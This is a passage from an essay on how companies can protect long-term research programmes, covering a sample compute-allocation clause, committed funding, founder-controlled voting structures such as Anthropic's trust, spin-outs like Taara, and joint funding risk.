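> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, the electrolyte programme may use 1,000 processors or 0.5% of the company's processors, whichever is greater. The company counts its processors on the first day of each quarter. The programme's processors must be of the same generation as those training the flagship model. Only work that the programme lead has chosen counts towards the allocation. The chief executive may borrow the processors for up to 30 days a year and must return the lost time within six months. The head of infrastructure reports the hours used to the programme lead and the board's audit committee every quarter. Only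 that committee may reduce the allocation, by a recorded vote with written reasons. The allocation ends if the prediction error is above 10% at the third annual review, provided the company has supplied everything promised here.

The percentage matters because the company doubles its stock of processors every year. Under this clause the team would have 1,000 at the start and 4,000 by the third review, the number it needed to test its method on a current model. But its allocation would keep growing, to 16,000 by the end of the fifth year, so the clause should probably also set a ceiling. The limit on borrowing would have saved the team most of the three months it lost in the second year. The condition at the end would have let the company stop the programme without an argument about resources.

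A clause like this can be expensive. If the flagship model could make much better use of the processors, the company loses that extra value for five years. The clause could also go unenforced when the team needs it most, because the programme lead is unlikely to sue her employer over an internal budget, and the directors on the committee may side with the chief executive.

Funding a project up front protects it better than promising to fund it later. ARPA-E commits a project's whole cost from one year's budget because Congress might give it nothing the next year. DARPA does not need to, because its budget is about ten times as large and much safer. Even committed money can be cancelled before it is paid out. In October 2025 the Energy Department cancelled awards worth $8 billion, of which it had not yet paid $7.6 billion, according to EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE's October Award Cancellations*.

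An AI company can commit some of a programme's funding in advance by buying processor time from an outside cloud provider on a contract it can't cancel. A new chief executive would then save none of that money by cutting the programme, unless she could use the processor time for something else. This helps protect a sound programme, but it also reduces the financial incentive to end a hopeless one.

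### Founder votes and trusts

A founder with enough votes can ignore shareholders who want quicker results. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public under an unusual version of this arrangement. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, will generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters.

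The founders' votes also do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). With less money at stake, they may be less tempted to chase the share price, but a bad decision will also cost them less.

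Lichtenberg reports that the founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it. The arrangement should therefore outlast any one founder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety one.

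The trust might find its powers hard to use. If the directors it elects dismissed a founder whom employees supported, the staff could rebel, as OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

This kind of control protects a leader's mistakes as much as her patience. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta in a similar way, was as free to shrink FAIR as he had been to fund it for a decade. Shareholders also could not have stopped him from keeping FAIR if it had been hopeless. Anthropic's structure makes it harder to replace the people who now support its interpretability research, but it doesn't reserve any computing power for that research if they lose interest.

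Voting control doesn't pay for computing either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The company will have to cover the gap from revenue or new funding, and customers and lenders can push for quick results even without votes.

### Moving the work outside

A company can also spin off a programme as a separate company with other investors. This makes most sense when the investors are more optimistic than the parent. Suppose the parent puts the chance of the example idea at 5%. Testing it in-house would then lose $10.5 million on average. Investors who put the chance at 10% might pay for the test and the development in return for 80% of the $2 billion. By their estimate, they would gain $33 million on average. The parent would pay for neither the test nor the development, and its remaining 20% would be worth $18 million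 on average by its own 5% estimate.

If the parent is as optimistic as the investors, the same deal is bad for it. Its 20% stake is worth $36 million, but the idea would have been worth $69 million in-house. A leader who spins out a programme only to reduce this year's costs could easily give away half its value.

The parent also has losses that aren't reflected in its share price. It can no longer move the team to urgent work or redirect it after a failed test, and its other researchers stop picking up the team's tools and ideas. The new company may also sell the results to rivals. The parent can protect itself to some extent in the deal, for example with a licence to use the results or the right to make the first offer if the new company is for sale. Google kept a closer tie to Discovery Loop by supplying money and computing power.

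Alphabet has sometimes spun out work from a failed project. In 2021 it closed Loon, X's project to provide internet access from balloons. By then, an X team had adapted Loon's laser links to work between points on the ground. In 2025 that work became Taara, an independent company in which Alphabet kept a minority stake. Investors wanted the technology, but Alphabet had first paid for years of work on the balloons.

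A spin-out no longer depends on its parent company's next leader, but it may depend more on its own. Fetzer (2021), in *The Persistence Dilemma in Long-Duration Creative Projects*, followed three startups and one established research organisation. The established organisation expected to drop some projects and used formal checkpoints to decide which. At the startups, leaders worked to turn their staff's doubts into commitment to the one core project. Four organisations are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense because a startup that stops its only project may have nothing else to do. If the electrolyte team spun out, the new head of the cloud division couldn't cancel its project, but there might also be nobody with the authority to overrule the team's lead if she continued for too long.

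Joint funding keeps the work partly inside the company and shares the cost. Whether it makes a programme safer depends on what happens when one backer leaves. Suppose there are two backers, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, whatever the other does. If the programme can survive on either one's money, the chance of losing it that year is 4%. If it needs both, the chance is 36%, compared with 20% for a programme with a single backer. Argo AI's second backer did not keep it alive once Ford stopped paying. For a partner to provide real protection, it has to promise, before money is short, that it will carry on alone.
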